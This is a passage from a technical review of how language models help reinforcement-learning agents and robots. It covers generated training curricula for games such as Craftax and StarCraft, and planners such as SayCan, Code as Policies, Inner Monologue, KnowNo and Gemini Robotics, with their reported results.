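Learning progress cannot help with a task the agent has never completed, however, because the success rate is zero whether the agent is close to succeeding or far from it. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) showed a small video model recordings of teams of units in the strategy game StarCraft, along with their win rate, and asked it to choose the next task. One team won none of its battles, but the video showed it gaining a clear advantage in numbers and then losing to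 the last enemy. The model kept the team on the same task, and its win rate rose to about 80%. The system trained better teams with the videos than with the text alone, and also did better than methods that choose tasks by numerical scores.

### Writing the training world as well as the goal

Every goal needs a test of success, and a fixed list of tests limits the goals a model can propose. Zhang and colleagues removed this limit in a simulated kitchen by having GPT-4 write each task twice, once as a sentence and once as a sequence of states that a program could check. For the task "Slice the potato with the knife", the check required first that the potato was visible, then that the knife was visible, and then that the potato was sliced. It did not require the agent to hold the knife, so the sentence and the check described slightly different tasks.

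Agents trained on GPT-4's tasks learned more of them than agents trained on random ones. But the random tasks were combinations of up to ten states, such as a broken egg, a potato in the sink and sliced bread, and most were far too hard. This comparison shows only that GPT-4's tasks were easier to learn.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has the model write code for the environment as well as for the task and its reward. In principle this allows any world that a program can describe, and the model could even write a new simulator. The paper acknowledges that some environments may resemble ones in the model's training data, although an online search found no matches. In practice, as Pantè and colleagues point out, the method needs a simulator whose worlds can be changed through code.

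A series of interesting worlds does not necessarily build towards a particular goal. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) used generated worlds to prepare an agent for one fixed and difficult game, Craftax. Craftax is a much larger successor to Crafter, with eight further floors and 67 achievements worth up to 226 points. An open-weight language model, Qwen3-235B, writes training levels for it as Python programs. Each program sets the starting map and inventory, specifies a goal, and can change rules such as how much damage enemies do.

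The system bases each new level on a "parent" level that the agent completes at least half the time and whose existing offspring are all still too hard. Among eligible parents, it favours those with high learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is greatest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as the agent masters the level. The language model receives the parent's description and the agent's success rates, describes a new level in words and then writes the code for it. In one case, after the agent had become good at making iron armour in a level that provided nearby resources and a ready-built workstation, the model wrote a new level without them.

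The agent spends at least 20% of its training in the real game. In generated levels, it earns a bonus for reaching the goal that is currently worth at least twice its average score in the real game. Without the bonus, agents ignored the goal and collected the game's easy rewards, such as those for eating. Their failures made the level look too difficult, which would have misled the model when it wrote the next one.

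After two billion steps, agents trained this way scored 48.55 on average in unseen Craftax worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, training in the ordinary game with no curriculum. The largest differences were in the later parts of the game. The agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, against 15% for the best alternative, and reached the second floor in 32%, against 9%. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which no other method managed. The table shows what happened when Mitsides and colleagues removed parts of the system.

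| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system, 235-billion-parameter model | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| 80-billion-parameter model | 45.88 |
| 30-billion-parameter model | 44.38 |
| Model chooses goals but cannot change the world | 42.82 |
| Model receives no information about the agent or parent level | 41.12 |
| No curriculum | 41.59 |

Choosing goals alone added about one point. Most of the gain came from changing the world to make a difficult goal easier to reach, for example by giving the agent equipment it could not yet make. The model's general knowledge of the game did not help on its own, since levels written without information about the agent did no better than no curriculum. Larger models wrote better levels, but this could be due to better reasoning or programming as well as better knowledge of games.

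### Whether the model's knowledge is what helps

Some of what ELLM appeared to know came from its prompt, which included seven sample suggestions to show the right format. Six of these were among the ten sensible goals that the agent was eventually rewarded for. Du and colleagues tested the effect of these samples by using a prompt with only two sample goals and more detailed instructions. The share of sensible suggestions fell from 65% to 34%, but agents explored about as well as before. So neither the samples nor the overall quality of the suggestions explains how well the agents explored.

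A later comparison found a smaller benefit. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, ran ELLM with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, in a fast reimplementation of Crafter. After five million steps, ELLM scored 28.4 and PPO with no language model scored 24.8, a difference within the variation between runs. The score averages achievement rates, giving extra weight to rare achievements. Average rewards were almost equal, at 12.2 and 11.9. Qi and colleagues queried the model only every 200 steps to save money, so many goals would have been out of date, and the original method might have done better.

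The time the queries take also matters. ELLM ran at about 90 steps a second and PPO at about 13,500, roughly 150 times as fast. Du and colleagues estimated that querying the model at every step would add 27 hours to a five-million-step run, and avoided most of this by storing and reusing answers. The extra computation would matter much less on a real robot, where each step is slow and expensive.

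Qi and colleagues reduced the computation by having a model write a goal-generating program once and update its goal priorities every two million steps. They also blocked most actions that the model considered irrelevant to the current goals. This agent scored 33.8 and ran about 20 times as fast as ELLM. In a longer test it scored 43.9. Removing the priorities lowered that score to 35.3, while removing the blocking lowered it only to 40.0.

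#### Predicting which practice will pay off

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, tested this kind of knowledge more directly. Learning progress measures how fast an agent is improving at a task, but a task may be useful mainly because it prepares the agent for other tasks. To estimate this preparatory value, they gave a language model descriptions of 256 Craftax goals and of the agent's training, and had it draw two graphs before training began.

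The first graph concerns usefulness. An arrow from one goal to another, with a strength between 0 and 1, means that learning the first should help with the second. The downstream potential D(m) of goal m adds up the importance of all the unsolved goals that m leads to, each multiplied by the strength of the best path to it. In simplified form, the priority of practising m is then

S(m) = LP(m) × [w(m) + α D(m)]

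where LP(m) is a measure of learning progress, w(m) is the importance of the goal itself and α sets how much its usefulness for other goals counts.

The second graph is for estimating the feasibility of goals the agent has rarely or never achieved. For each goal, the model lists a few others that an agent would normally master first. The feasibility estimate is the weighted average of the agent's current success rates on them. Suppose the goal is to hold 64 pieces of wood, and the model gives a weight of 0.7 to holding 32 and 0.3 to holding 16. If the agent manages these 50% and 90% of the time, the estimate is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. The agent spends about a tenth of its training on goals chosen this way, including goals it has never achieved.

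In the first experiment, only one target goal counted and the other 255 were available for practice. With both kinds of guidance, agents reached the dungeon in 44% of episodes, placed a furnace in 79% and held 64 wood in 17%. With learning progress alone, the figures were 2%, 0% and 0%. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods did about equally well in the end, but the guided agents learned faster. Agents that practised only the target failed at all four.

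Learning progress was at a disadvantage in this experiment because only the target had any importance, so the method had no basis for choosing among the other 255 goals. To check whether the content of the usefulness graph mattered, Pappalardo and colleagues shuffled the names of its goals, and agents kept only some of the benefit. In the successful runs on the dungeon and furnace, the shuffled graph happened to favour a real prerequisite, such as getting a wooden pickaxe before placing a furnace. These results are good evidence that correct links between goals helped. The feasibility estimates were less useful, speeding up learning on some targets but delaying it on the furnace.

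Whether a repetitive task is worth practising depends on the target. Zhang and colleagues treated collecting more wood as a distraction, but agents in the experiment learned to hold 64 pieces by practising with smaller amounts.

When all 256 goals counted equally, the language model helped less. Agents guided by it learned somewhat faster early on, but by the end they did about as well as those using learning progress alone. The advantage lasted only for agents that could use behaviour learned for one goal as a step towards another, which succeeded 31.3% of the time with guidance and 25.5% without. Predicting that one goal will help with another seems to be more useful to an agent that can reuse what it has learned.

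#### A curriculum without a language model

A person who knows the game can also write these links down. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for Craftax, using rules instead of a language model. It makes practice tasks from the game's list of achievements and starts many of them from the agent's earlier progress, such as the tools it had and the floor it had reached. It favours tasks that have high learnability and lead to valuable achievements, adjusts the difficulty of some as the agent's success rate changes, and keeps part of the training in the ordinary game.

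Three runs averaged 46.70 and three further runs averaged 46.08, compared with 41.91 for the same kind of agent without a curriculum. Both averages are close to the 45.88 that Mitsides and colleagues reported for their 80-billion-parameter model, and below the 48.55 for their largest. Zhu and colleagues caution that the two studies used different software versions and evaluation procedures. But the studies' scores without a curriculum are nearly the same, at 41.91 and 41.59, which suggests that the comparison is roughly valid.

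It is less clear which of the rules matter. Removing either the saved progress or the changes in difficulty lowered the average by less than a point, and removing both lowered it by 1.6 points, with large differences between runs. Zhu and colleagues did not test a version that had the same assistance but chose tasks at random, so the selection rules may contribute little.

They chose this design after studying a language-model curriculum that enforced prerequisites too rigidly. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote the levels, and a scheduler allowed a target only once the agent's success rate on each prerequisite had passed 30%. In the first five runs they examined, success at entering the gnomish mines never rose above 20%, so the scheduler never allowed 27 later achievements as targets. Another rule rejected levels that skipped the usual route to a deep floor. With both rules in force, none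 of three runs reached a modest standard on four skills in the mines. When Zhu and colleagues removed only the rule about floors, all three did. Three runs with a randomly rewired list of prerequisites also reached it. Correct information about the order of tasks can therefore hinder an agent if the system uses it to forbid practice. Pappalardo and colleagues used it only to set priorities.

The rule-based result shows that a language model is not the only practical source of knowledge about a game, at least for one well-understood game. It does not show that such knowledge is unnecessary, because the rules contain a great deal of it, including recipes, floors and a hand-written map of which achievements depend on which. The model's advantage is that nobody has to write such a map for each new game, although Mitsides and colleagues still had to build an interface through which the model could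 change Craftax. This advantage depends on the game working roughly as the model predicts, which is not the case in the altered worlds of *Mars*.

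## Choosing steps the agent is able to carry out

An agent that has learned a set of skills still has to choose among them when someone asks for help with a larger task. Translating a language model's suggestion into the nearest permitted step ensures that the agent has a skill of that name, but the skill may not work in the current situation. For example, a robot that knows how to pick up a sponge may be in a room without one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, which combines a language model's estimate of how useful each skill would be with an estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed in the current situation.

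### How SayCan scores a skill

Each skill π has a short description ℓ, such as "find a sponge". SayCan gives Google's PaLM language model the instruction i and the steps taken so far, then reads off the probability that PaLM assigns to each description as the continuation. That probability, p(ℓ | i), is the usefulness score. Because PaLM scores the robot's existing skills rather than writing the next step itself, the plan cannot include a step the robot has no skill for, such as using a vacuum cleaner.

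The feasibility score comes from a value function, which estimates the total reward a policy will collect from a given state onwards. If the reward is 1 for finishing the skill and 0 otherwise, with no discount for delay, the expected total is simply the probability of success. A value function for "pick up the sponge" therefore doubles as an affordance estimate, p(c | s, ℓ), where s is the current state and c means that the robot completes the skill. SayCan picks the skill with the highest product:

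π* = arg max p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

SayCan multiplies the two scores on the assumption that a skill that succeeds advances the instruction with probability p(ℓ | i) and a skill that fails never does. The robot runs the highest-scoring skill, then SayCan appends the skill's description to the plan and scores the skills again from the new state. It stops when "done" scores highest.

Suppose someone says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" The numbers below are illustrative.

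| Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

SayCan chooses "find a sponge", whereas the language model alone would choose "pick up the sponge" even though no sponge is in reach. Once the robot is next to a sponge, picking it up might score 0.6 for usefulness and 0.8 for feasibility, and the product, 0.48, would be the highest in the next round. For a similar request, the real robot's plan was to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user and stop.

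### Results in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen, where the robot's skills had been trained, and in a real one. They had defined 551 skills but used only those that worked reliably and suited longer tasks, mainly picking things up, putting them down and travelling between places. Three raters judged whether each plan could achieve the instruction and, separately, whether the robot achieved it. Each counted as a success if at least two raters said yes. In the mock kitchen, 84% of plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of tasks. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

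Without the feasibility term, only 67% of plans were correct, so the share of bad plans doubled. The loss was largest on 11 instructions whose right answer depended on where the robot was or what it was holding, where the number of correct plans fell from seven (64%) to two (18%). On 15 instructions that spelled out the steps, such as "pick up the apple and move it to the trash", the success rate was 93% with or without the term. This is what one would expect if the term supplies information about the robot's situation, though 11 instructions are few. The overall gain also depends on which method SayCan is compared with. When the model wrote freely and its steps were translated by embedding, 74% of plans were correct, so SayCan's advantage over the better of the two methods without a feasibility term was 10 points.

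Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance estimates. On long tasks, the model often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. With FLAN, a weaker language model, the robot performed worse, producing correct plans 70% of the time and completing 61% of tasks.

The robot often failed even when its plan was correct. For the spelled-out instructions in the real kitchen, 93% of plans were correct, but the robot completed only 47% of the tasks. When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them, mostly because it did not open the drawer wide enough or close it fully. Ahn and colleagues name the range and quality of the skills as the system's main bottleneck.

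### Where the feasibility estimates come from

In the kitchen experiments, only "pick up" had a learned value function, although the formula suggests one for every skill. Ahn and colleagues rescaled its values by hand, so that 0.2 or less became 0 and 0.5 or more became 1. The robot already knew where objects were, so "find a sponge" meant driving to a stored position. The feasibility score for this skill depended on distance, on a scale that ran to 100 metres, so it would be close to 1 anywhere in a kitchen. "Put down" always scored 1, because they relied on the language model to favour it only after something had been picked up, and "done" always scored 0.1.

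These constants matter because SayCan compares products across different skills. In the spill example, if the list didn't include "find a sponge", the robot would go to the table, a feasible but useless step, because 0.048 is greater than 0.025.

Learned estimates have a different weakness in that they are reliable only in situations similar to the training data. In *Text2Motion*, Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023) point out that a value function may give a "spuriously high" score to an unfamiliar input, such as placing a dish that the robot is not holding. They train several networks to make the same estimate and reject the step if the answers vary too much, since the networks tend to disagree more where they had little training data. This catches many bad estimates, but it can only remove options and cannot determine whether an unfamiliar step would have worked.

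Collecting more data takes a lot of labor. SayCan's manipulation skills drew on 68,000 demonstrations, which operators recorded by remote control with ten robots over 11 months. *Grounding Language with Visual Affordances over Unstructured Data* (Mees, Borja-Diaz and Burgard, 2022) describes a less laborious way to collect data for a different kind of affordance, namely where in the image to act. Operators moved a robot around without a set task. Whenever they closed the gripper, a program marked that spot in the preceding camera images, on the assumption that something useful was there. Fewer than 1% of the recordings needed a written instruction. The resulting model takes an instruction such as "move the sliding door to the right" and predicts where to reach, after which a learned policy takes over. The model does not estimate how likely the action is to succeed.

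### Steps that do not come from a list

SayCan has to score every skill at every step, which becomes slow when skills combine many objects with many places. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, moved the feasibility check inside the sentence. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Grounded Decoding weights each candidate token by a grounding function p_G, which scores how well the command so far fits the state s:

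p(w₁…w_N | s, i) ∝ ∏ₙ p_LM(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁, i) × p_G(w₁…wₙ | s)

Here wₙ is the nth token of the command and p_LM is the language model's probability. The grounding function must score unfinished commands. "Pick up the" should score highly if the robot can pick up anything. Once the next word names an object, such as "sponge" or "apple", the score should stay high only if that object is within reach. The language model can thus compose a command that nobody listed in advance, as long as each word keeps the command feasible.

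The grounding function can be a rule instead of a value function. In a box-packing task, Huang and colleagues added a rule that gave a score near zero to any command containing "knife" or "red", which stood for hazardous objects. Grounding raised the success rate from 54% to 88% in a set of simulated mazes with long and vague instructions, and from 28% to 50% on unfamiliar tasks with blocks and bowls on a simulated table.

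In a direct comparison with SayCan, Grounded Decoding mainly saved computation. SayCan succeeded 64% of the time. Grounded Decoding succeeded 50% of the time when it chose the best token at each step, and 60% when it considered several partial commands at once. SayCan processed about 114 times as many tokens as the first version and 26 times as many as the second.

A planner with an open vocabulary can still issue commands that the robot's policy is unable to carry out. *Grounded Decoding* relied on policies that accept free-form sentences, as current vision-language-action models do. According to *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), such models accept any instruction but do best on short behaviours like those in their training data. Because the robot's abilities are no longer listed, it is harder for a planner to choose steps within them.

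### Programs instead of skill names

Some requests are awkward to express as a choice of skill. To "move the coke can a bit to the right", a SayCan-style planner needs a skill for moving things a bit to the right. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead had a language model write a short Python program. The program can call perception functions, which report what objects are present and where, and control functions, which move the arm or gripper. For the coke can, it moves the gripper to the can until the can is in its grasp, closes the gripper, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate, moves there and lets go. The model turns "a bit" into a number, and nobody has to train a new skill. If the program calls a function that does not exist, the system prompts the model to write it.

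On simulated table-top tasks with unfamiliar instructions and objects, programs succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote its steps in ordinary language. Programs also succeeded on 62% of unfamiliar tasks that required geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, which the ordinary-language planner could not express. A policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations beat the programs on geometric tasks it had practised, 97% to 89%, but almost always failed on new ones. Liang and colleagues also ran programs on real robots but reported no success rates for those runs.

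Code as Policies lacks SayCan's feasibility term. It assumes that every instruction is possible and does not estimate beforehand whether the program will work. Perception errors also carry through to the robot's actions. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that such programs treat the reported positions of objects as correct, so a better program cannot make up for an inaccurate detector. If the detector places the can five centimetres too far left, the gripper will miss it.

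The functions can also hide much of the difficulty. One of Liang and colleagues' examples calls a ready-made function that picks up one object and puts it on another, so the language model does little more than choose the objects. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this help matters by giving 12 language models the same seven robot tasks with different sets of functions. Average success fell steadily as they replaced convenient functions with the basic ones that robot programmers use, for example to find an object's outline or calculate joint angles. With basic functions and one attempt, no model matched programs written by human experts, which succeeded 88.5% of the time. The experts had an advantage because they could test and debug their programs first. The newest models tested dated from late 2025.

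High-level functions thus pose the same trade-off as SayCan's skills, making each choice easier but ruling out whatever their designers left out. Letting models write the functions can loosen this trade-off. Fu and colleagues had a model extract nine reusable functions from successful programs. A system that otherwise used only basic functions matched or beat the experts' programs on four of the seven tasks when it had these nine functions, several candidate programs at each turn and feedback after each attempt. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), coding agents write, test and revise a lasting collection of tools. A frontier model chooses a tool, sets its parameters and decides again after the tool has run. This is close to SayCan's loop, except that the list of skills can grow.

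### Removing what is irrelevant

A feasible step can be irrelevant to the task. This is a large problem in AlfWorld, a text-based household simulator that tells the agent which actions it can take at each moment. A kitchen may have 30 cupboards and drawers to open, and an agent without prior knowledge can easily spend more than 50 steps looking for one object. In *Plan, Eliminate, and Track*, Wu, Min and colleagues (2023) used language models to reduce the search and left the choice of action to a smaller policy trained on demonstrations.

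The "plan" part splits a task such as "heat some apple and put it in the fridge" into taking, heating and placing the apple. The "eliminate" part uses a question-answering model to score how relevant each object and container is, and removes those scoring below 0.4 from the description. The "track" part checks after each step whether the current sub-task is finished. Filtering removed 40% of objects on average and kept 91% of those that a perfect player would use. The table shows success rates for policies trained on 140 demonstrations.

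| Version | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 25% | 9% |
| With filtering | 25% | 11% |
| With planning and tracking | 35% | 15% |
| With all three | 52.5% | 27.5% |

Filtering alone had almost no effect, but it helped a lot when combined with sub-tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant objects are easier to identify when the goal is narrower.

After training on the full training set, the system completed 60% of tasks in new rooms when people had phrased the goals in their own words. A version of GPT-2 trained to write the actions directly completed 57%. When the goals used the standard wording, GPT-2 completed 95% and the system completed 67.5%. Language models therefore helped most with unfamiliar phrasing.

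The filter's main errors came from deleting the container that held the object. AlfWorld sometimes puts an apple in the rubbish bin, where people would not normally look for one. SayCan would give the bin a low score, but the robot could still go there if the other options scored lower. Once the filter deletes the bin, the agent cannot find the apple. In Zhu and colleagues' curriculum, too, correct general knowledge did harm when the system used it to forbid things.

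### Steps that work now and cause failure later

SayCan estimates whether a skill will succeed from the current state, but a skill can succeed in a way that makes the next one fail. In one of Lin and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to pull a box closer with a hook before it can pick the box up. Only some of the places where it can grip the hook leave enough length to reach the box, but "pick up the hook" scores well whichever grip the robot uses.

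Text2Motion evaluates a sequence of skills before the robot moves. It predicts the state after each skill, multiplies the success estimates, and adjusts details such as the grip to maximize the product. It also has the language model write down the goal in advance, for example that the blue box is on the rack, and accepts a plan only if the predicted states meet that goal. This check replaces SayCan's "done" score, which caused many early stops.

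Across six kinds of table-top task, Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier language-model planners. The comparison included a variant of SayCan that used less computation by scoring only the language model's top suggestions. On long tasks, this variant completed between half and four-fifths of the sub-goals but succeeded less than 20% of the time, as one would expect if most steps worked but an early one had made the goal unreachable. Lin and colleagues chose tasks in which early steps affect whether later ones are possible, so the gap would be smaller for simpler tasks such as fetching a drink. Text2Motion also needs the position of every relevant object and a model of what each skill does.

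The problem has persisted since the systems of 2023. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, still describes an open gap in which a plan makes sense in words but the motion planner keeps rejecting it because it is geometrically infeasible.

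## Revising the plan from what happened

A plan made of feasible, relevant steps still fails if the robot drops something halfway through and carries on. SayCan adds each skill to the record of its plan whether or not the skill worked, so the language model continues as if every earlier step had succeeded. This verification mismatch does more harm as tasks get longer.

Suppose a task has ten steps and the robot completes each one 90% of the time. If a single failure ruins the task, the robot succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the robot notices each failure and retries the step once, a step fails only when both attempts do, which happens 1% of the time. The task then succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Even one retry for the whole task would raise the rate to about 70%, because the robot could also succeed after failing once at any of the ten steps, and each of those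 ten cases has probability 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰.

These figures assume that the robot notices every failure and can still repeat the step. A robot that noticed only half of its failures would complete 94.5% of steps and 57% of tasks. Retrying also doesn't help when the plan itself is wrong, such as a plan to mine diamonds in Minecraft with a wooden pickaxe, which can never yield a diamond.

### Feedback as text

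The simplest remedy is to write what happened into the language model's prompt before it chooses the next step. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) tried this with three kinds of feedback, without further training the language model. Success detection reports whether the last skill worked. Scene description lists the objects in view or, in one version, the parts of the goal that the robot has achieved. Human feedback answers questions that the planner generates about the scene or the person's preferences.

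In one experiment, a real robot arm had to finish a stack of three blocks or sort food and condiments onto separate plates. Huang and colleagues added random errors of a few millimetres to its movements to cause failures it would have to recover from. The robot completed 20% of tasks when its list of objects was made only once, at the start. Updating the list after every step raised this to 45%, success reports alone to 40%, and the two together to 90%. Without updated lists, the plans left out objects hidden at the start, and without success reports, the robot did not retry failed grasps. There were only ten runs per task, but the differences are large.

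A success report covers only the last action, so it can miss earlier work the robot has undone, such as a half-built tower it knocked over. In a simulated version of the task, the robot stacked all the blocks in 4% of attempts with object lists alone and in 10% when it also received success reports. Replacing the success reports with a description of its overall progress raised the rate to 26%.

Huang and colleagues also returned to SayCan's kitchen, where in some runs they interfered with the robot to make its skills fail.

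| Success rate | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Moving objects and travelling | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Using drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Moving objects, with interference | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Moving objects and travelling, with interference | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Using drawers, with interference | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
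| All runs | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Feedback helped most when people interfered, as one would expect, since SayCan had no explicit way to retry. Each row covers few runs, so the totals are more reliable than the figures for individual rows. In the kitchen, people supplied the object lists, so the results in the last column depend on better perception than the robot had. Even with this help, the planner sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed using objects that were not there.

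Huang and colleagues gave examples of a planner responding to human input but did not measure the effect of that input. In one example, the robot failed to lift a purple block, a person said it was too heavy, and the planner proposed finding a lighter one. In another, a person changed the goal partway through and later told the robot to finish the previous task, and the planner switched correctly both times.

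### Explaining a failure before replanning

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* that long tasks often require an explanation of why a step failed, as well as a report that it did. Their system, DEPS, plays Minecraft, where getting a diamond takes at least 13 sub-goals in the right order.

When the policy fails to reach a sub-goal, a program turns game data, such as the inventory and type of terrain, into a short description. The language model compares this description with what the sub-goal requires, writes down what went wrong and rewrites the plan. For example, if the policy fails to mine something with a wooden pickaxe, the model may explain that the sub-goal requires a stone one and add steps for making it.

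DEPS also has a selector for choosing between several possible next sub-goals. This neural network predicts how many game steps each sub-goal would take from the current situation, and the system favours the quickest. For example, any tree provides wood, but in a savanna the selector chooses acacia because no other kind grows there. The estimate serves a similar purpose to SayCan's value functions but measures time instead of the chance of success.

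DEPS succeeded 48.6% of the time across 71 tasks, with 30 runs per task, and 39.4% of the time without the selector. Wang and colleagues rebuilt several earlier methods for Minecraft and gave them the same policy. Inner Monologue succeeded 21.6% of the time and Code as Policies 25.8%. The comparison with Code as Policies is fairer, because Inner Monologue ran on a different language model from DEPS. Neither comparison separates the benefit of the explanations from that of the descriptions, but the number of times the model could revise its plan clearly mattered.

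| Type of task | No revisions | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | No set limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic items, such as a wooden door | 28.6% | 50.6% | 68.1% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Equipment, such as a leather helmet | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 15.2% | 29.2% |
| Iron items, such as a sword | 0.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 12.6% |
| A diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Better plans could not make up for a weak policy. Wang and colleagues ran DEPS in a text-only world that keeps Minecraft's recipes and mining rules but needs no policy to carry out the steps. DEPS obtained the diamond there in 50% of attempts and the iron items in about 70%. So most of the failures on these tasks in the real game came from carrying out the plan, although planning still failed for the diamond in half of the text-only attempts.

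### Asking for help when several steps are plausible

Feedback comes too late to prevent a harmful mistake, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person before it acts.

The language model first proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds option E, "an option not listed here". The program then asks the model which option is right and reads the probability of each letter. Scoring letters works better than scoring whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

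These probabilities are not reliable in themselves, since a model can be confident and wrong. KnowNo therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples with known answers. Ren and colleagues collected N example scenarios and marked the right answer y in each. If f(y) is the probability the model gave to that answer, the example's score is

κ = 1 − f(y)

so a high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely. To allow an error rate of ε, the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q. In a new scenario, the program keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

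With 400 examples and an allowed error rate of 15%, q is the 341st score. Suppose q is 0.8. The program then keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.6 to the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal one, the program keeps both and the robot asks. If the model gives them 0.9 and 0.05, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

With this threshold, the program keeps the right option at least 85% of the time, even if the language model is inaccurate, provided the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples. The new scenario's score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest 341 at least 341/401, or 85%, of the time. Whenever it does, the program keeps the right option.

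For a task with several steps, the program scores each example by the lowest probability the model gave to any of its correct steps, so one threshold covers the whole plan. Ren and colleagues also make the threshold slightly stricter so that the guarantee holds for at least 99% of the example sets they might have drawn, not just on average across them.

The guarantee applies to the success rate over many new scenarios, not to each kind of request, so a robot could meet the 85% target overall and still do badly with, say, microwaves. It also assumes that new scenarios resemble the examples statistically, that the text given to the model describes every relevant object, that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses, and that people answer correctly. It therefore doesn't cover missed objects or failed grasps.

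In a real kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks. In a sorting task with a target of 75%, it completed 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It needed help at 58% of steps and in 92% of runs, although the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. The guarantee doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model for this purpose, KnowNo still met its target for plans in the kitchen scenarios, but it asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

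### A slower planner above a faster policy

Current robots often use two models. A slower VLM reads the request and the camera images and issues short commands, and a faster VLA turns each command into movement. The commands are ordinary sentences, so the VLM is not limited to a list of skills.

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) builds both levels from the same 3-billion-parameter VLM. The upper level writes a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks. If a person says "that's not trash" while the robot is holding a bowl, the upper level can visually identify the object they mean and command the lower level to put it back.

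Training the upper level takes examples that pair a request and a scene with the right command. Shi and colleagues took recordings of people operating the robots by remote control and cut them into segments of one to three seconds, each with a label such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". They then used another VLM to write, from the images and the label, a request that might have prompted the action, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The upper level learned to produce the label from the images and the invented request. Every command in these examples therefore describes something a robot has done, even though the requests are invented.

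Shi and colleagues tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, running each method 20 times per task. An evaluator who did not know which method was running judged whether each command suited the request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy was on average more than 40% higher than that of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, when each generated commands for the same VLA. GPT-4o sometimes generated commands to pick up another object when the robot's gripper was full, and once generated "pick up bermuda triangle".

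When trained without the invented requests, the upper level gave commands that suited the scene but ignored the user's restrictions, such as adding pickles to a sandwich when the user had ruled them out. A single VLA trained on the same data, including the invented requests, often went back to clearing everything off the table. When an expert typed the commands, the lower-level VLA carried them out almost without error, so most of the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong command. A weakness is that the upper level learns what the lower-level VLA can do only from the training examples and has no estimate of whether a particular command will work.

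In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), the upper level also determines when each step is finished. Asked to pack a suitcase for London, it can look up the weather, choose the clothes and send the VLA commands such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA generates short notes for its own use before moving. In one run, a bottle slipped out of a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left, and the next note was to pick it up with the left hand.

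On eight long tasks, the VLA alone made at most 44% of the possible progress, while the two-level system often made close to 80%. This comparison overstates the benefit of planning, because several of the tasks required a web search, which only the upper level could do. A better test kept the same VLA and changed the planner from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM with extra training in spatial reasoning and planning for robots.

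| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or command | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans and commands. The VLA itself also failed less often, perhaps because it received clearer commands, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

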